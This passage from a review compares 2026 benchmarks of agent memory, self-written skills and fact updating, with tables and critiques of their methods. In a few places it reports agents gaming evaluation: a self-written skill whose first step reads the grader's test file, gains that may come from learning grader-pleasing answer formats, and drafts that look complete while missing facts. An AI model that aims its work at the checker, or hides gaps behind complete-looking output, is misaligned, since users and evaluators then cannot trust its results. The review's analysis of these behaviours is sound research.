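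The drop in forgetting overstates the filter's benefit, because an agent that learns less from the warm-up has less to forget. With AWM and harmful histories on code, forgetting fell by 13.1 points, but the reported scores imply that the gain from the warm-up also shrank by 12 points. Forward transfer, which reflects both changes, rose by only 1.7 points. For HippoRAG-v2 in the same condition, forgetting fell by 16.8 points and forward transfer rose by 3.3. An agent that withheld every memory would show no forgetting apart from chance, so a fair test of the filter must also measure transfer and average score, and account for the extra model call for each task.

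All these results come from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in two domains, and the same model supplied one of the three votes used to produce the labels. A stronger model might ignore misleading memories without a filter, or make better use of helpful ones. The labels measure how a single example affects a model whose context is otherwise empty. The same task may have a different effect after an agent has summarised it, merged it with others and retrieved it 60 tasks later.

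### Streams with something to reuse

In AgentCL, released in June 2026, Shu and colleagues control the content of a stream more directly. Their "compositional" streams include earlier work that can be reused, while their "naive" streams are ordinary ones. The tasks cover coding, deep research and language understanding. Shu and colleagues also designed MemProbe, a memory system that stores past interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable experiences.

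A public leaderboard, Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, lists their coding results as average accuracy in percent:

| Memory system | Naive stream | Compositional stream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| MemProbe | 43.1 | 66.7 |
| ExpRAG | 39.6 | 62.5 |
| ReMem | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| DC-RS | 35.4 | 48.6 |
| LangMem | 39.6 | 44.4 |
| Mem0 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
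| AWM | 44.5 | 39.6 |

None of the seven memory systems beat the agent without memory on the naive stream, but four did on the compositional stream, where MemProbe gained 21.9 points. The agent without memory scored the same on both streams, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain this pattern. A researcher who tested on only one stream could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about whether memory helps with coding from one who tested only on the other.

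Compositional streams measure what memory can achieve when past tasks contain something to reuse, and real work may offer less to reuse. MemProbe may also lead because it suits the streams, which its own designers built. The large advantage did not carry over to separate coding tasks that the agents had not trained on, where Shu and colleagues report a best score of 71.7% after a compositional stream and 70.8% after a naive one.

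### Keeping similar tasks together

*LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested order on a larger scale, with 10 environments and more than 13,000 tasks. The environments include household chores in a text world, online shopping, customer service and database queries. The agents learn from 12,489 training tasks with recorded solutions, some generated by GPT-4.1, rather than from their own attempts. They then face 1,230 test tasks.

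LifeMem, the memory system they propose, sorts these records into groups that follow a similar workflow, even if they come from different environments, and writes one general skill for each group. When a new record arrives, a language model decides whether it belongs to an existing group or needs a new one. A group that grows past 50 records splits if they have become too varied. To measure this, the system scales each record's embedding xᵢ to length 1 and takes the length of their average:

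R = |(1/n) Σ xᵢ|

If all n records point in the same direction, R is 1. The system splits a large group when R falls below 0.95.

Qiu and colleagues compared three orders. In the grouped order, the agent finished one environment before the next, with similar environments side by side and easier ones first. The random order mixed everything. In the buffered order, tasks arrived at random, but the system collected five of the same type before adding them to memory together. These are the average test scores:

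| Model | No memory | Grouped | Random | Buffered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.84 | 44.13 | 39.63 | 41.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.14 | 48.02 | 44.34 | 46.73 |

Putting the training records in random order removed 29% of GPT-4o-mini's gain from memory and 53% of DeepSeek's. The agents took the test after receiving all the records, so they had the same experience by then in every order. Any real difference must therefore come from how the system grouped and summarised the records as they arrived. Buffering changed only the time at which records entered the memory, and it recovered 45% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 65% for DeepSeek, which supports this explanation. But Qiu and colleagues report one score per order without error margins, so the exact shares are uncertain.

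Qiu and colleagues also measured forgetting, as the percentage change in the score on each environment from when the agent learned it to the end of the stream. With LifeMem, scores rose by an average of 3.1% to 6.7%, depending on the model. With Synapse, which retrieves raw records, they fell by 0.6% to 7.0%, and with AutoSkill by 6.2% to 9.1%. These figures come from the grouped order, which is the most favourable to LifeMem. Qiu and colleagues don't give figures for forgetting in the random order.

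### What a benchmark should report about order

Researchers disagree about which order is realistic. Ye and colleagues argue that users may submit tasks in any order, so an agent that needs easy tasks first is unreliable. Qiu and colleagues chose the grouped order because tasks that arrive close together in practice are often related. Both can be right, because a help desk may receive unrelated requests all day while a programmer may spend a month on one project. A benchmark should therefore include at least one order that resembles its intended use and several random ones, and report the results separately.

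Ye and colleagues recommend several runs as well as several task orders. Three runs in each of five orders would show how much of the variation comes from order and how much from chance. At their figure of about $25 for a WebArena run without memory, this would cost roughly $375 per method, plus the cost of writing and reading memories. Every agent, including the stateless control, should face the same set of orders, because changes that earlier tasks leave in an environment can make even an agent without memory sensitive to order.

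Benchmarks should also report the control's score at each position in the stream, so that readers can see whether the tasks get harder. Because PATH-Bench and AgentCL both found that results depend on what an agent can learn from earlier tasks, benchmarks should publish the full task sequences and some measure of how much the earlier tasks can help with each later one.

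## Do skills that agents write for themselves help on later tasks?

Agents that write their own skills usually do better than agents that keep nothing between tasks, but not reliably better than agents that just keep their history. AutoSkill's results in PATH-Bench, where it helped with code but not with tool use, fit this pattern. Four benchmarks from 2026 test self-written skills more directly, and their results differ on how much the skills themselves contribute.

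### One skill file, from writing to reuse

In harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex, a skill is a folder containing a text file, `SKILL.md`, that opens with a name and a short description, followed by instructions. The folder can also hold scripts. *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the full text of one such skill, `excel-formula-tasks`, which Claude Opus 4.6 maintained while working through a series of spreadsheet tasks. The model revised the skill after a task about hospital beds, in which it had to fill a workbook with lookup formulas, summary statistics and a weighted average.

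The agent first has to draw a correct procedure from what happened. It had used openpyxl, a Python library that writes formulas into a workbook without calculating them, so a program that reads the cells' stored results finds none. The agent inserted the results into the file's underlying code in several passes, corrupted some formulas, and started again from the original workbook. It correctly revised the skill to insert all the results in one pass.

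The script saved with it is less sound. According to its comments, it calculates lookups, arithmetic and statistics, but the code handles only cells that copy another cell, such as `=B12`, and skips all other formulas. If a workbook contains a few such cells, the script reports that it has patched them and stops. An agent that noticed the skipped formulas would have to patch the file a second time, which the skill warns against. The skill's first step is to find and read the test file that will check the agent's work. That is useful in a benchmark, but people who need a spreadsheet rarely supply a test file.

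The description then has to match later requests, because the agent uses it to decide whether to open the file. This one mentions `.xlsx` workbooks, lookups, weighted totals and yellow cells to fill. The agent might not open the file if asked to "update the staffing model".

Even a well-described skill can't help unless the agent opens it. In SkillFlow, Qwen-Coder-Next wrote more than five skills per series of tasks but consulted them in only 12% of tasks.

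Finally, the agent has to adapt the procedure. The skill's sample lookup formula points to rows 21 to 38 of a sheet called Data, where the hospital records were. The skill includes a step to map each workbook's layout first, but an agent that copied the formula unchanged could get an error or a plausible but wrong number. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 successfully reused repaired skills of this kind.

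### Eleven models on series of office tasks

SkillFlow contains 166 tasks in 20 series of eight or nine. The tasks in each series follow the same workflow, such as comparing an old PDF with a current spreadsheet, in different settings and get progressively harder. An agent starts each series without skills. After every task, the model receives a record of the attempt and an automatic checker's notes on what was missing or wrong. It can then add, revise or delete skills. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

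| Model | No skills | Own skills | Change | Skills written per series | Tasks in which it consulted a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7 | 71.1 | +8.4 | 1.1 | 46% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.3 | 34.9 | +6.6 | 2.5 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4 | 55.4 | +6.0 | 2.6 | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.1 | 36.8 | +3.6 | 1.1 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.4 | 60.8 | +2.4 | 1.5 | 61% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.4 | 56.0 | +0.6 | 1.5 | 67% |
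| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 53% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 37.4 | 36.8 | −0.6 | 4.6 | 51% |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 45.2 | 44.6 | −0.6 | 5.5 | 12% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 24.7 | 24.1 | −0.6 | 5.2 | 67% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 52.4 | 46.4 | −6.0 | 1.1 | 85% |

A change of 0.6 points is a single task, so five of the models were essentially unaffected. The average change was +1.8 points. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a few well-maintained skills work better than many narrow ones. Consistent with this, none of the three models that wrote more than four skills per series improved. But GPT-5.3-Codex wrote as few skills as Opus 4.6, and its score fell the most. It also consulted its skills more than any other model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that once a mistaken skill enters the library, models often repeat the mistake on later tasks, and that models differ more in how well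 they repair bad skills than in how well they write skills.

When given its full history instead of skills, Opus 4.6 completed 51.0% of tasks, 11.6 percentage points fewer than with no history.

### Do skills add anything to the history?

Keeping the history worked much better in *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026). The benchmark has five streams of 100 tasks, one each for law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work, selected from a pool of about 30,000 tasks in existing benchmarks. Each stream runs from easy to hard. GPT-5.4 judged whether doing one task would help with another for 200 pairs in each field, and within each level of difficulty, the tasks likely to help with the most others come first. The finance stream starts with finding a company's cash balance in a table. Task 35 adds a growth rate, task 50 involves judging whether the manufacturer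 3M could cover its short-term debts, and task 81 requires a program that calculates a company's cost of capital.

After each task, the agent reads the grader's feedback and may write or revise skills. In the sequential runs it keeps its history and skills throughout the stream. The isolated runs are the stateless control. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Field | GPT-4o: isolated | Sequential | GPT-5.3-Codex: isolated | Sequential | Opus 4.7: isolated | Sequential |
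|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 28.6 | 28.0 | 58.5 | 62.9 | 55.6 | 59.5 |
| Finance | 13.5 | 18.5 | 43.5 | 49.5 | 41.4 | 44.2 |
| Healthcare | 29.7 | 42.4 | 37.9 | 61.4 | 42.2 | 63.1 |
| Office | 23.1 | 30.8 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 74.2 |
| Mathematics | 10.0 | 20.0 | 67.0 | 74.5 | 66.0 | 65.2 |

Experience raised the score in 13 of 15 cases, and the average gain over all 15 was 7.1 points. More than half of the total gain came from healthcare. The average gain in the other four fields was 4.2 points.

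To find out what the skills contributed, Guan and colleagues ran two of the models in three fields with the same history and feedback but no way to write skills:

| Model and field | Isolated | History only | History and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, law | 58.5 | 61.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, finance | 43.5 | 48.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, healthcare | 37.9 | 65.5 | 61.4 |
| Opus 4.7, law | 55.6 | 60.8 | 59.5 |
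| Opus 4.7, finance | 41.4 | 39.8 | 44.2 |
| Opus 4.7, healthcare | 42.2 | 65.8 | 63.1 |
| Average | 46.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 |

On average, agents did no better with both the skills and the history than with the history alone. The skills may still help agents that don't have the history, but no run tested this.

The results also differed by type of task, which the average doesn't show. On questions with a short, fixed answer, agents with skills did better than agents with only their history in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. On open-ended questions, which a language model graded against a list of criteria, agents with only their history did better in five of six. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills help an agent follow a fixed procedure but can make it stick too closely to earlier solutions on open-ended tasks.

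Retrieving excerpts from past attempts worked less well than keeping the whole history. On healthcare, Opus 4.7 scored 57.4 with retrieval and 65.8 with its full history.

### Two simple chores before a harder one

*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compares agents that use a full record of earlier tasks with agents that use only the skills they wrote from them. The tasks take place in a simulated home, where at each step the agent sees a picture and picks an action from a list. A basic task, such as putting a cup on a table, takes at least 6 steps, and an advanced one, such as tidying a room, takes at least 12. The agent first attempts two related basic tasks, then attempts the advanced task with either the full record of both or only a skill file that it wrote about them. The agent may take up to three more steps than the shortest solution. The table gives the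 percentage of 100 advanced tasks that each agent completed.

| Harness and model | No experience | Full record | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen3.8-Flash | 8 | 44 | 33 |
| Hermes, GPT-5.6-Terra | 11 | 16 | 34 |
| OpenClaw, Qwen3.8-Flash | 5 | 35 | 38 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.6-Terra | 12 | 39 | 22 |
| Codex, Qwen3.8-Flash | 4 | 34 | 33 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Terra | 11 | 52 | 26 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.8-Flash | 3 | 27 | 31 |
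| Claude Code, GPT-5.6-Terra | 9 | 31 | 25 |
| Average | 8 | 35 | 30 |

The full record and the skill file both helped every agent. Agents scored higher with the full record in five of eight cases, but each score is based on 100 tasks, so differences of less than about 13 points could be due to chance. The three larger differences all involve GPT-5.6-Terra, which did better with the full record in OpenClaw and Codex and with the skill file in Hermes.

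Huang and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that agents recombine skills from basic tasks, but the agents may have learned something simpler. Every interaction with an object in these tasks takes three steps, such as walking to a cup, looking at it and picking it up. An agent could learn this pattern from any one task and apply it to the rest. In a follow-up with two harnesses, a single basic task raised success from 8–10% to 28–40%, and adding up to five more brought no steady improvement. Experience also reduced how often agents chose impossible actions by 13 to 20 percentage points. A run with unrelated basic tasks would help show whether agents had learned anything more specific than this pattern.

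### Skills written by people

Good skills can help a great deal. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 kinds of task, including filling in court forms and counting objects in videos, with two to six variants of each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 10.2% without skills and 74.5% with skills written by people. The gap would be smaller on ordinary tasks, because the benchmark includes only variants that the agent failed at least half the time without a skill and that an agent had solved at least once with the human-written skill.

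Six Claude and Gemini models then wrote skills for the same tasks, each working from a single variant. Sonnet 4.6 attempted all the variants with every set of skills, so differences in results mainly reflect the skills.

| Who wrote the skills | Solved | Skills that the agent used | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.2% | – | 727,000 |
| People | 74.5% | 88% | 590,000 |
| Models, in one draft | 30.4% | 71% | 461,000 |
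| Models, revising after their own attempt | 31.1% | 67% | 390,000 |
| Models, revising with a teacher's help | 27.5% | 60% | 528,000 |
| Models, following Anthropic's Skill Creator procedure | 27.3% | 84% | 406,000 |

The best of the four methods for generating skills closed only a third of the accuracy gap between agents with no skills and agents with human-written ones. When Zhong and colleagues repeated part of the test, accuracy had a standard deviation of 13 to 17 points, so the methods are too close to rank. The models' skills worked about as well on new variants of a task as on the variant they were written from, so the main problem was missing knowledge rather than overfitting to one example. A third of the human-written skills included scripts, compared with about 1% or less of the models' skills.

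Zhong and colleagues also report that in SkillsBench, the earlier benchmark that supplied most of their tasks, skills that models wrote in one draft did not help on average. Such skills probably looked better in SkillLearnBench because it kept only tasks that agents usually failed, so a bad skill could not lower scores much. Human-written skills helped in both benchmarks, which shows that a good skill file can improve results but not that a model can write one.

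### Why do the results differ?

A model's strength explains little about whether its skills help. GPT-5.3-Codex gained an average of 8.4 points in ContinualSkillBench but lost 6.0 in SkillFlow, using the Codex harness in both. One difference is that it also kept its history in ContinualSkillBench. When Guan and colleagues separated the effects of skills and history, its skills lowered the score by 0.5 points on average, so they may have been of little use in either benchmark. GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex (384 compared with 205), but reused them less often and got lower quality ratings for them. It still gained 7.0 points, more than Opus 4.7's 6.1.

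Stronger models don't always write better skills. In SkillLearnBench, agents solved 28.2% of tasks with skills that Opus 4.6 wrote in one draft, compared with 38.8% with those from Sonnet 4.6. For a task about earthquakes near the edges of tectonic plates, Opus wrote a skill, with a teacher's help, that hard-coded the plate's name and the map projection, so it failed on variants that needed others. Sonnet's version searched for the right column names and used a more general projection. But hard-coded details can also help. In the video task, skills written with a teacher's help specified how closely an image had to match and led to 53% success, compared with 40% for human-written skills and 20% for skills from the other three methods.

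Feedback can help agents improve the skills they write, but it doesn't help every model. Zhong and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 revise its skills over four rounds on three kinds of office task. Accuracy rose steadily when a teacher who had seen the human-written skills answered the model's questions. Without a teacher, accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply. Across all the tasks, with fewer rounds, the three Claude models averaged 34.3% with a teacher and 29.8% when revising alone, while the three Gemini models averaged 20.7% with a teacher and 32.4% alone.

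Feedback might also explain why history helped in ContinualSkillBench and hurt in SkillFlow. The history in ContinualSkillBench included the grader's comments. The SkillFlow paper describes adding the record of past interactions, but doesn't mention the checker's notes that the skill-writing model received. Rerunning the SkillFlow control with those notes would test this explanation.

Overlap between tasks does not predict the gains well. SkillFlow's tasks share a workflow by design, yet the average improvement was small. For ContinualSkillBench, Guan and colleagues estimated what share of the core skills needed for each task had appeared earlier in the stream. Healthcare had the lowest share (23%) but the largest average gain (19.0 points), while office work had the highest share (46%) and gained only 3.9 points.

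This makes more sense given that the estimate deliberately leaves out skills such as putting an answer in the required format. On healthcare questions with a short, fixed answer, GPT-5.3-Codex's accuracy rose from 32% to 86%, and it reached the same 86% with history alone. It is unlikely to have learned that much medicine from a few dozen questions, so it may have learned how to write answers the grader would accept. One of Opus 4.7's healthcare skills includes instructions to write the output file first, and to cover several aspects of a question because a language model may be grading against a list of criteria.

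The effect of skills on running cost and token use also varies. In SkillFlow, Opus 4.5's running cost per task fell by 33% when it used its own skills, while Sonnet 4.6's rose by 46% with no improvement in its success rate. SkillLearnBench's figures work out at roughly 7.1 million tokens per solved task without skills, 1.3 million with skills that models revised on their own, and 0.8 million with human-written skills. These figures exclude the tokens the models used to write the skills.

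## What happens as memory grows and facts change?

After months of use, an agent has more memories to search than a new one, and more of them are out of date. Its answers can get worse even though its model stays the same.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who buys 10 packs of snacks a week and calculates that two weeks require 20. The user later cuts the weekly amount to 7, then asks how many packs to order for a two-week school trip. The assistant needs separate abilities to recall the weekly amount, recognise that 7 has replaced 10, and work out that the order should be 14 packs. A perfect search for "snack packs" returns 10, 20 and 7 without showing which are out of date, and an assistant that knows the current amount is 7 can still repeat the old total of 20.

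### Four ways for a memory to age

AgingBench, first released in May 2026, tracks how an agent's reliability changes over many sessions. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Compression loses details when the agent condenses or rewrites its memory. In one run, a user mentioned in session 4 that they were loyal to the skincare brand VelvetEssence. The agent rewrote its summary after every session, and by session 30 the line about the brand had drifted to near the end. The next five rewrites exceeded the word limit, so the harness cut off the end of each, and the brand disappeared.
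- Interference occurs when similar memories crowd out the right one. A user gives their library membership number, then over the following months mentions an uncle's and a cousin's. The agent looks up the user's number and finds the cousin's.
- Revision failures occur when an outdated value survives a change. A user moves from one coworking space to another several times, and the agent names one they have left.
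- Maintenance losses follow a change to the agent itself. Its operator replaces the model that writes its memory, and the new model drops facts that the old one had kept. Zhu and colleagues also put flushing or migrating a memory store in this group, but they tested only model replacement.

### Histories with known answers

A program generates the histories by inserting statements at chosen points in ordinary conversations about subjects such as budgeting or software planning. The statements include facts about the user, similar facts about other people, and changes to facts. Because the program records what it inserted and when, it can compute the right answer to each question as of any session. Simple rules, rather than a language model, score the agent's answers. GPT-6-Sol, a stronger model than any in the main tests, answered 99.0% of the questions correctly when given the whole history,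 so nearly all of them are answerable.

The main histories have 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens. All the facts appear in the first eight sessions. The agent answers the same questions about eight of these facts at ten checkpoints, from session 8 to session 50, with its memory frozen during each test. Questions about attributes that change come with similar questions about attributes that never change.

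Each fact in these histories has 12 competing facts, and three attributes take 24 different values each. Zhu and colleagues made the histories unusually dense by packing the competing material of 200 sessions into 50, so an agent's performance would probably decline more slowly in ordinary use.

To measure maintenance losses, each history is run twice. One run switches to a different memory-writing model at session 30, while the other keeps the original. Both runs use the same model to answer questions. The measure is how many of the facts stored at session 8 are still in memory at session 50. Ordinary compression affects both runs, so the difference between them shows the effect of replacing the model.

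### Did the agent fail to write, find or use the fact?

A wrong answer doesn't show which part of the memory system needs repair. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask the same questions under three conditions:

1. The agent uses its own memory and its own search.
2. The agent uses its own memory, but a perfect search returns every stored item that contains the right value or a competing one.
3. The agent receives the original messages that state the right and competing values.

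Neither the second nor the third condition tells the agent which value is right. The differences in accuracy then give three errors:

retrieval error = accuracy(2) − accuracy(1)

writing error = accuracy(3) − accuracy(2)

use error = 1 − accuracy(3)

Here are invented scores for three agents that all answer half the questions correctly:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own memory, own search | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
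| Own memory, perfect search | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Original messages | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Retrieval error | **0.35** | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Writing error | 0.10 | **0.40** | 0.05 |
| Use error | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.40** |

Agent A needs a better search, Agent B needs to record more information or record it more clearly, and Agent C needs a model that makes better use of what it reads. For each agent, the three error rates add up to 0.50, the share of questions it got wrong.

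In a real case, a user said that their budget app, PennyTrack, worked with ZephyrBank, and later that Alex's app, CoinWatch, worked with StarlingBank. At session 50, six of seven memory systems wrongly named StarlingBank as the bank for the user's app. Three of the six answered correctly when given perfect search. One of those three had originally found both banks but missed the message saying that CoinWatch was Alex's. The other three answered correctly only when given the original messages. One of these, Mem0, had stored a note that "it" worked with StarlingBank without recording what "it" was, and none of its notes linked ZephyrBank to PennyTrack.

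The method can understate retrieval errors. If an agent recorded a fact badly and would also have failed to find it, perfect search doesn't help, and the whole failure counts as a writing error. Some agents keep their entire memory in the context and have no search to replace. For these, Zhu and colleagues check whether the right value is in the memory text. They count a missing value as a writing error and an overlooked one as a retrieval error.

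### What ten memory systems lost

The table shows the losses with GPT-6-Luna, in percent. Compression is the share of facts whose value is no longer in memory at session 50. Interference is the fall in accuracy since session 8 on facts that are still in memory. Revision is the share of changed attributes for which the agent gives a value other than the current one. Maintenance is the additional share of facts lost after GPT-4o-mini took over writing the memory.

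| System | What it keeps | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Raw messages | 0 | 37 | 54 | – |
| HippoRAG 2 | Messages linked in a graph | 0 | 27 | 59 | 0 |
| A-Mem | Linked notes | 0 | 36 | 74 | 0 |
| MemoryOS | Messages, topic summaries and a user profile | 0 | 22 | 85 | 0 |
| LightMem | Extracted memories | 1 | 23 | 52 | 0 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 8 | 18 | 35 | 1 |
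| SimpleMem | Extracted memories, with planned searches | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Self-managed | A notebook that the model edits | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Summarize | A summary rewritten after each session | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| Consolidating | The latest session and a summary of the rest | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |

Systems that kept nearly everything rarely lost a fact, but most of them often gave outdated answers. The two summary systems usually avoided outdated values but lost most of the facts that never changed. Their losses depend partly on the word limit, which Zhu and colleagues set at about 2% of the length of the summarized conversations. Consolidating's interference score means little, because only about four of its 144 facts were still in memory at session 50.

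Zhu and colleagues correctly conclude that no system does best on all four mechanisms, but two came close with Claude Haiku 5.5. The notebook's losses were 1%, 3%, 4% and 0%, and SimpleMem's were 0%, 4%, 6% and 0%. The notebook has no word limit, which probably helps.

A better model helps most when it also maintains the memory or reads the whole history. This table gives the percentage of facts that agents recalled correctly at session 50:

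| Model | Full history in context | Notebook | Naive RAG | Consolidating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 19 | 58 | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 32 | 18 | 44 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 79 | 88 | 62 | 6 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 94 | 87 | 62 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 | 92 | 69 | 8 |

With the full history in context, GPT-4o-mini fell from 93% at session 8 to 8%, while Haiku 5.5 did not decline. Naive RAG gained much less from the better model, since a model can't use messages that the search doesn't return. For a history of this length, the newest models recall single facts best with the full history in context and no memory system.

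Replacing the model can make a memory better or worse. When GPT-6-Luna replaced GPT-4o-mini in a notebook memory, the agent kept 21 percentage points more of its facts than it would have without the change. The reverse change lowered retention by 18 points. Newer models can also do worse. When Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 in the Consolidating memory, the agent lost 64 points more, because Haiku 5.5 preserves fewer facts in that system. In each case the store carried over intact, and any facts lost disappeared as the new model rewrote it. Systems that don't rewrite their memory barely changed. Replacing the search index as well could affect them, but this hasn't been tested.

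The four mechanisms are also harder to separate than the table suggests. In another run with the VelvetEssence history, GPT-4o-mini kept a notebook and recorded the brand there as a store. When asked for the user's favourite cosmetics brand, it named MoonAura, which came from a note about a neighbour. This counts as interference because "VelvetEssence" was still in the notebook, although the model first went wrong when it wrote the note. After session 24, the model deleted 86 notes in one update and kept five. By session 50, it confidently answered with a roommate's favourite brand.

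### Keeping track of repeated changes

In longer histories, with 200 sessions and about 444,000 tokens, Zhu and colleagues varied how many values an attribute had taken. They asked GPT-6-Luna for the current value, the one before it, and the number of values so far. These are the percentages correct at session 200:

| Values so far | Naive RAG: current | Previous | Number | Full history: current | Previous | Number |
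|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97 | 93 | 69 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| 10 | 96 | 82 | 46 | 97 | 89 | 61 |
| 20 | 53 | 21 | 0 | 94 | 78 | 17 |
| 30 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 83 | 64 | 6 |

Naive RAG performed much worse once there were more values than one search returns. Using the full history solved most of that problem for finding the current value, but not for counting how often it had changed. As Zhu and colleagues suggest, an agent that needs this count would do better to keep a running total than to reconstruct it from the record.

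### Learning a pattern and replacing a fact

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, test learning and updating separately in MemoryAgentBench. In the learning test, agents read about 103,000 tokens of labelled examples, such as bank customers' questions sorted into 77 categories, and then classify new ones. In the updating test, which they call selective forgetting, agents read a long list of numbered facts in which later entries contradict earlier ones. They tell agents that the higher-numbered fact is newer and should be used. Some questions require one fact, and others require combining several, such as where a person's spouse died.

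| Agent | Classification | Updates: one fact | Updates: several facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recent text in context | 82% | 45% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, keyword search | 75% | 48% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HippoRAG 2 | 61% | 54% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 | 32% | 18% | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini, full text in context | 84% | 78% | 28% |

An agent can therefore be good at learning from examples and poor at replacing old facts. Classification suits an agent that can see many examples at once. Hu and colleagues argue that search is poorly suited to classification because it returns only a few passages.

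No agent in the main comparison scored above 28% on questions that combined several facts. GPT-5-mini's errors on single facts don't fully explain this. If it had an independent 78% chance of getting each fact right, it would still correctly answer 37% of questions that chain four facts.

With a 6,000-token list, o4-mini, a reasoning model, answered every single-fact question correctly and 80% of the others. With 32,000 tokens, those scores fell to 61% and 14%. Its main problem can't be that it rejects the newer facts for conflicting with its training, even though they are false versions of true ones, because it did well on the shorter list. The models in this test are now old, and GPT-6-Luna's results in AgingBench suggest that newer ones handle direct updates much better, although the two tests are not directly comparable.

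### When the current fact is already in view

Agents can give outdated answers even in short conversations. StateMemBench, released by Fan, Liu and colleagues in August 2026, uses conversations of about 3,000 to 15,000 tokens. In one of them, a user decides to leave any quarterly bonus under $1,900 in the current account, put any bonus over $6,200 into a retirement account, and use amounts in between for other purposes. When a bonus of $7,017 arrives, the user says it will go into the retirement account. A later bonus is only $1,517, and the user asks whether to top up the retirement account "like last time". The right answer is to leave the money in the current account, because the bonus is under $1,900.

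Each of the 322 questions has a right answer and a planted wrong one, usually an outdated value. With the whole conversation in context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 15% correctly and chose the planted answer 64% of the time. About half of its correct answers came from the 39 control questions, in which the earlier value still held. On the other 283, it was right about 8% of the time. Mem0 raised its overall accuracy only to 18%.

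These scores show that the failure exists but don't measure how common it is. Fan and colleagues kept most scenarios only if Claude Haiku 4.5 fell for the trap in at least three of five attempts, and they turned off the models' reasoning. They also tested only small and mid-sized models, once each.

An experiment on LongMemEval, an existing test with questions about long chat histories, gives a better idea of how often this kind of error occurs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions despite receiving all the conversations needed to answer them. Two language models, acting as judges, agreed that it had used outdated or incomplete facts in 16 of the 36, or about 5% of all the questions. Human reviewers of similar cases were less inclined to accept this diagnosis.

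Many of these failures did not involve an outdated value. Ten of the 16 cases came from questions that combined several sessions, and only two came from questions about an updated fact. When asked how many fish tanks the user had, for example, one agent said two instead of three. The number of tanks had not changed, but the user had mentioned the smallest one only once.

Better instructions can help. Fan and colleagues told models to list every value of the relevant facts in order, identify the current one, and recalculate anything that depended on it. On 60 StateMemBench questions, the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Mem0 rose from 28% to 72%. Part of that gain came from also receiving the conversation, since the model reached 57% with the same text and general instructions to summarise what was relevant. Across six memory and retrieval systems and two models, the specific instructions added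 15 to 32 points over the general ones. The models could therefore often work out the current facts but didn't do so unless told to. On LongMemEval, switching from the general to the specific instructions made little difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, perhaps because the specific ones target the traps built into StateMemBench.

### Using memory to act

Agents have more trouble recalling a fact when nobody asks for it directly. Zhu and colleagues turned some AgingBench questions into requests. For example, a question about the name of the user's nutritionist became a request to draft an email to "my current nutritionist". Accuracy fell for every memory system they tested this way. Most of the failed drafts still looked complete, and the agent asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of them.

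*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 701 tasks whose later steps depend on earlier ones. The agents buy six compatible products, plan a trip as more travellers join, search the web under a growing list of conditions, or work through a chain of results from a mathematics or physics paper. In one shopping task, the agent has bought a compact soundbar and needs a television mount. The instructions say a compact soundbar goes with a swivelling mount, not a low-profile one. An agent with its full history chose correctly. Another searched its memory, found the rule but not the earlier purchase, and bought the wrong mount.

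The table shows the percentage of whole tasks completed. The third column gives the best result among nine memory and retrieval systems.

| Task | GPT-5-mini, full history | GPT-5-mini, best memory system | Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Group travel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Web search | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 21 | 25 | 37 |
| Physics | 50 | 60 | 40 |

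Memory systems helped most with web search, where the record of a task averages about 122,000 tokens. One of them raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 6% to 35%. In shopping, memory systems did worse than using the full history.

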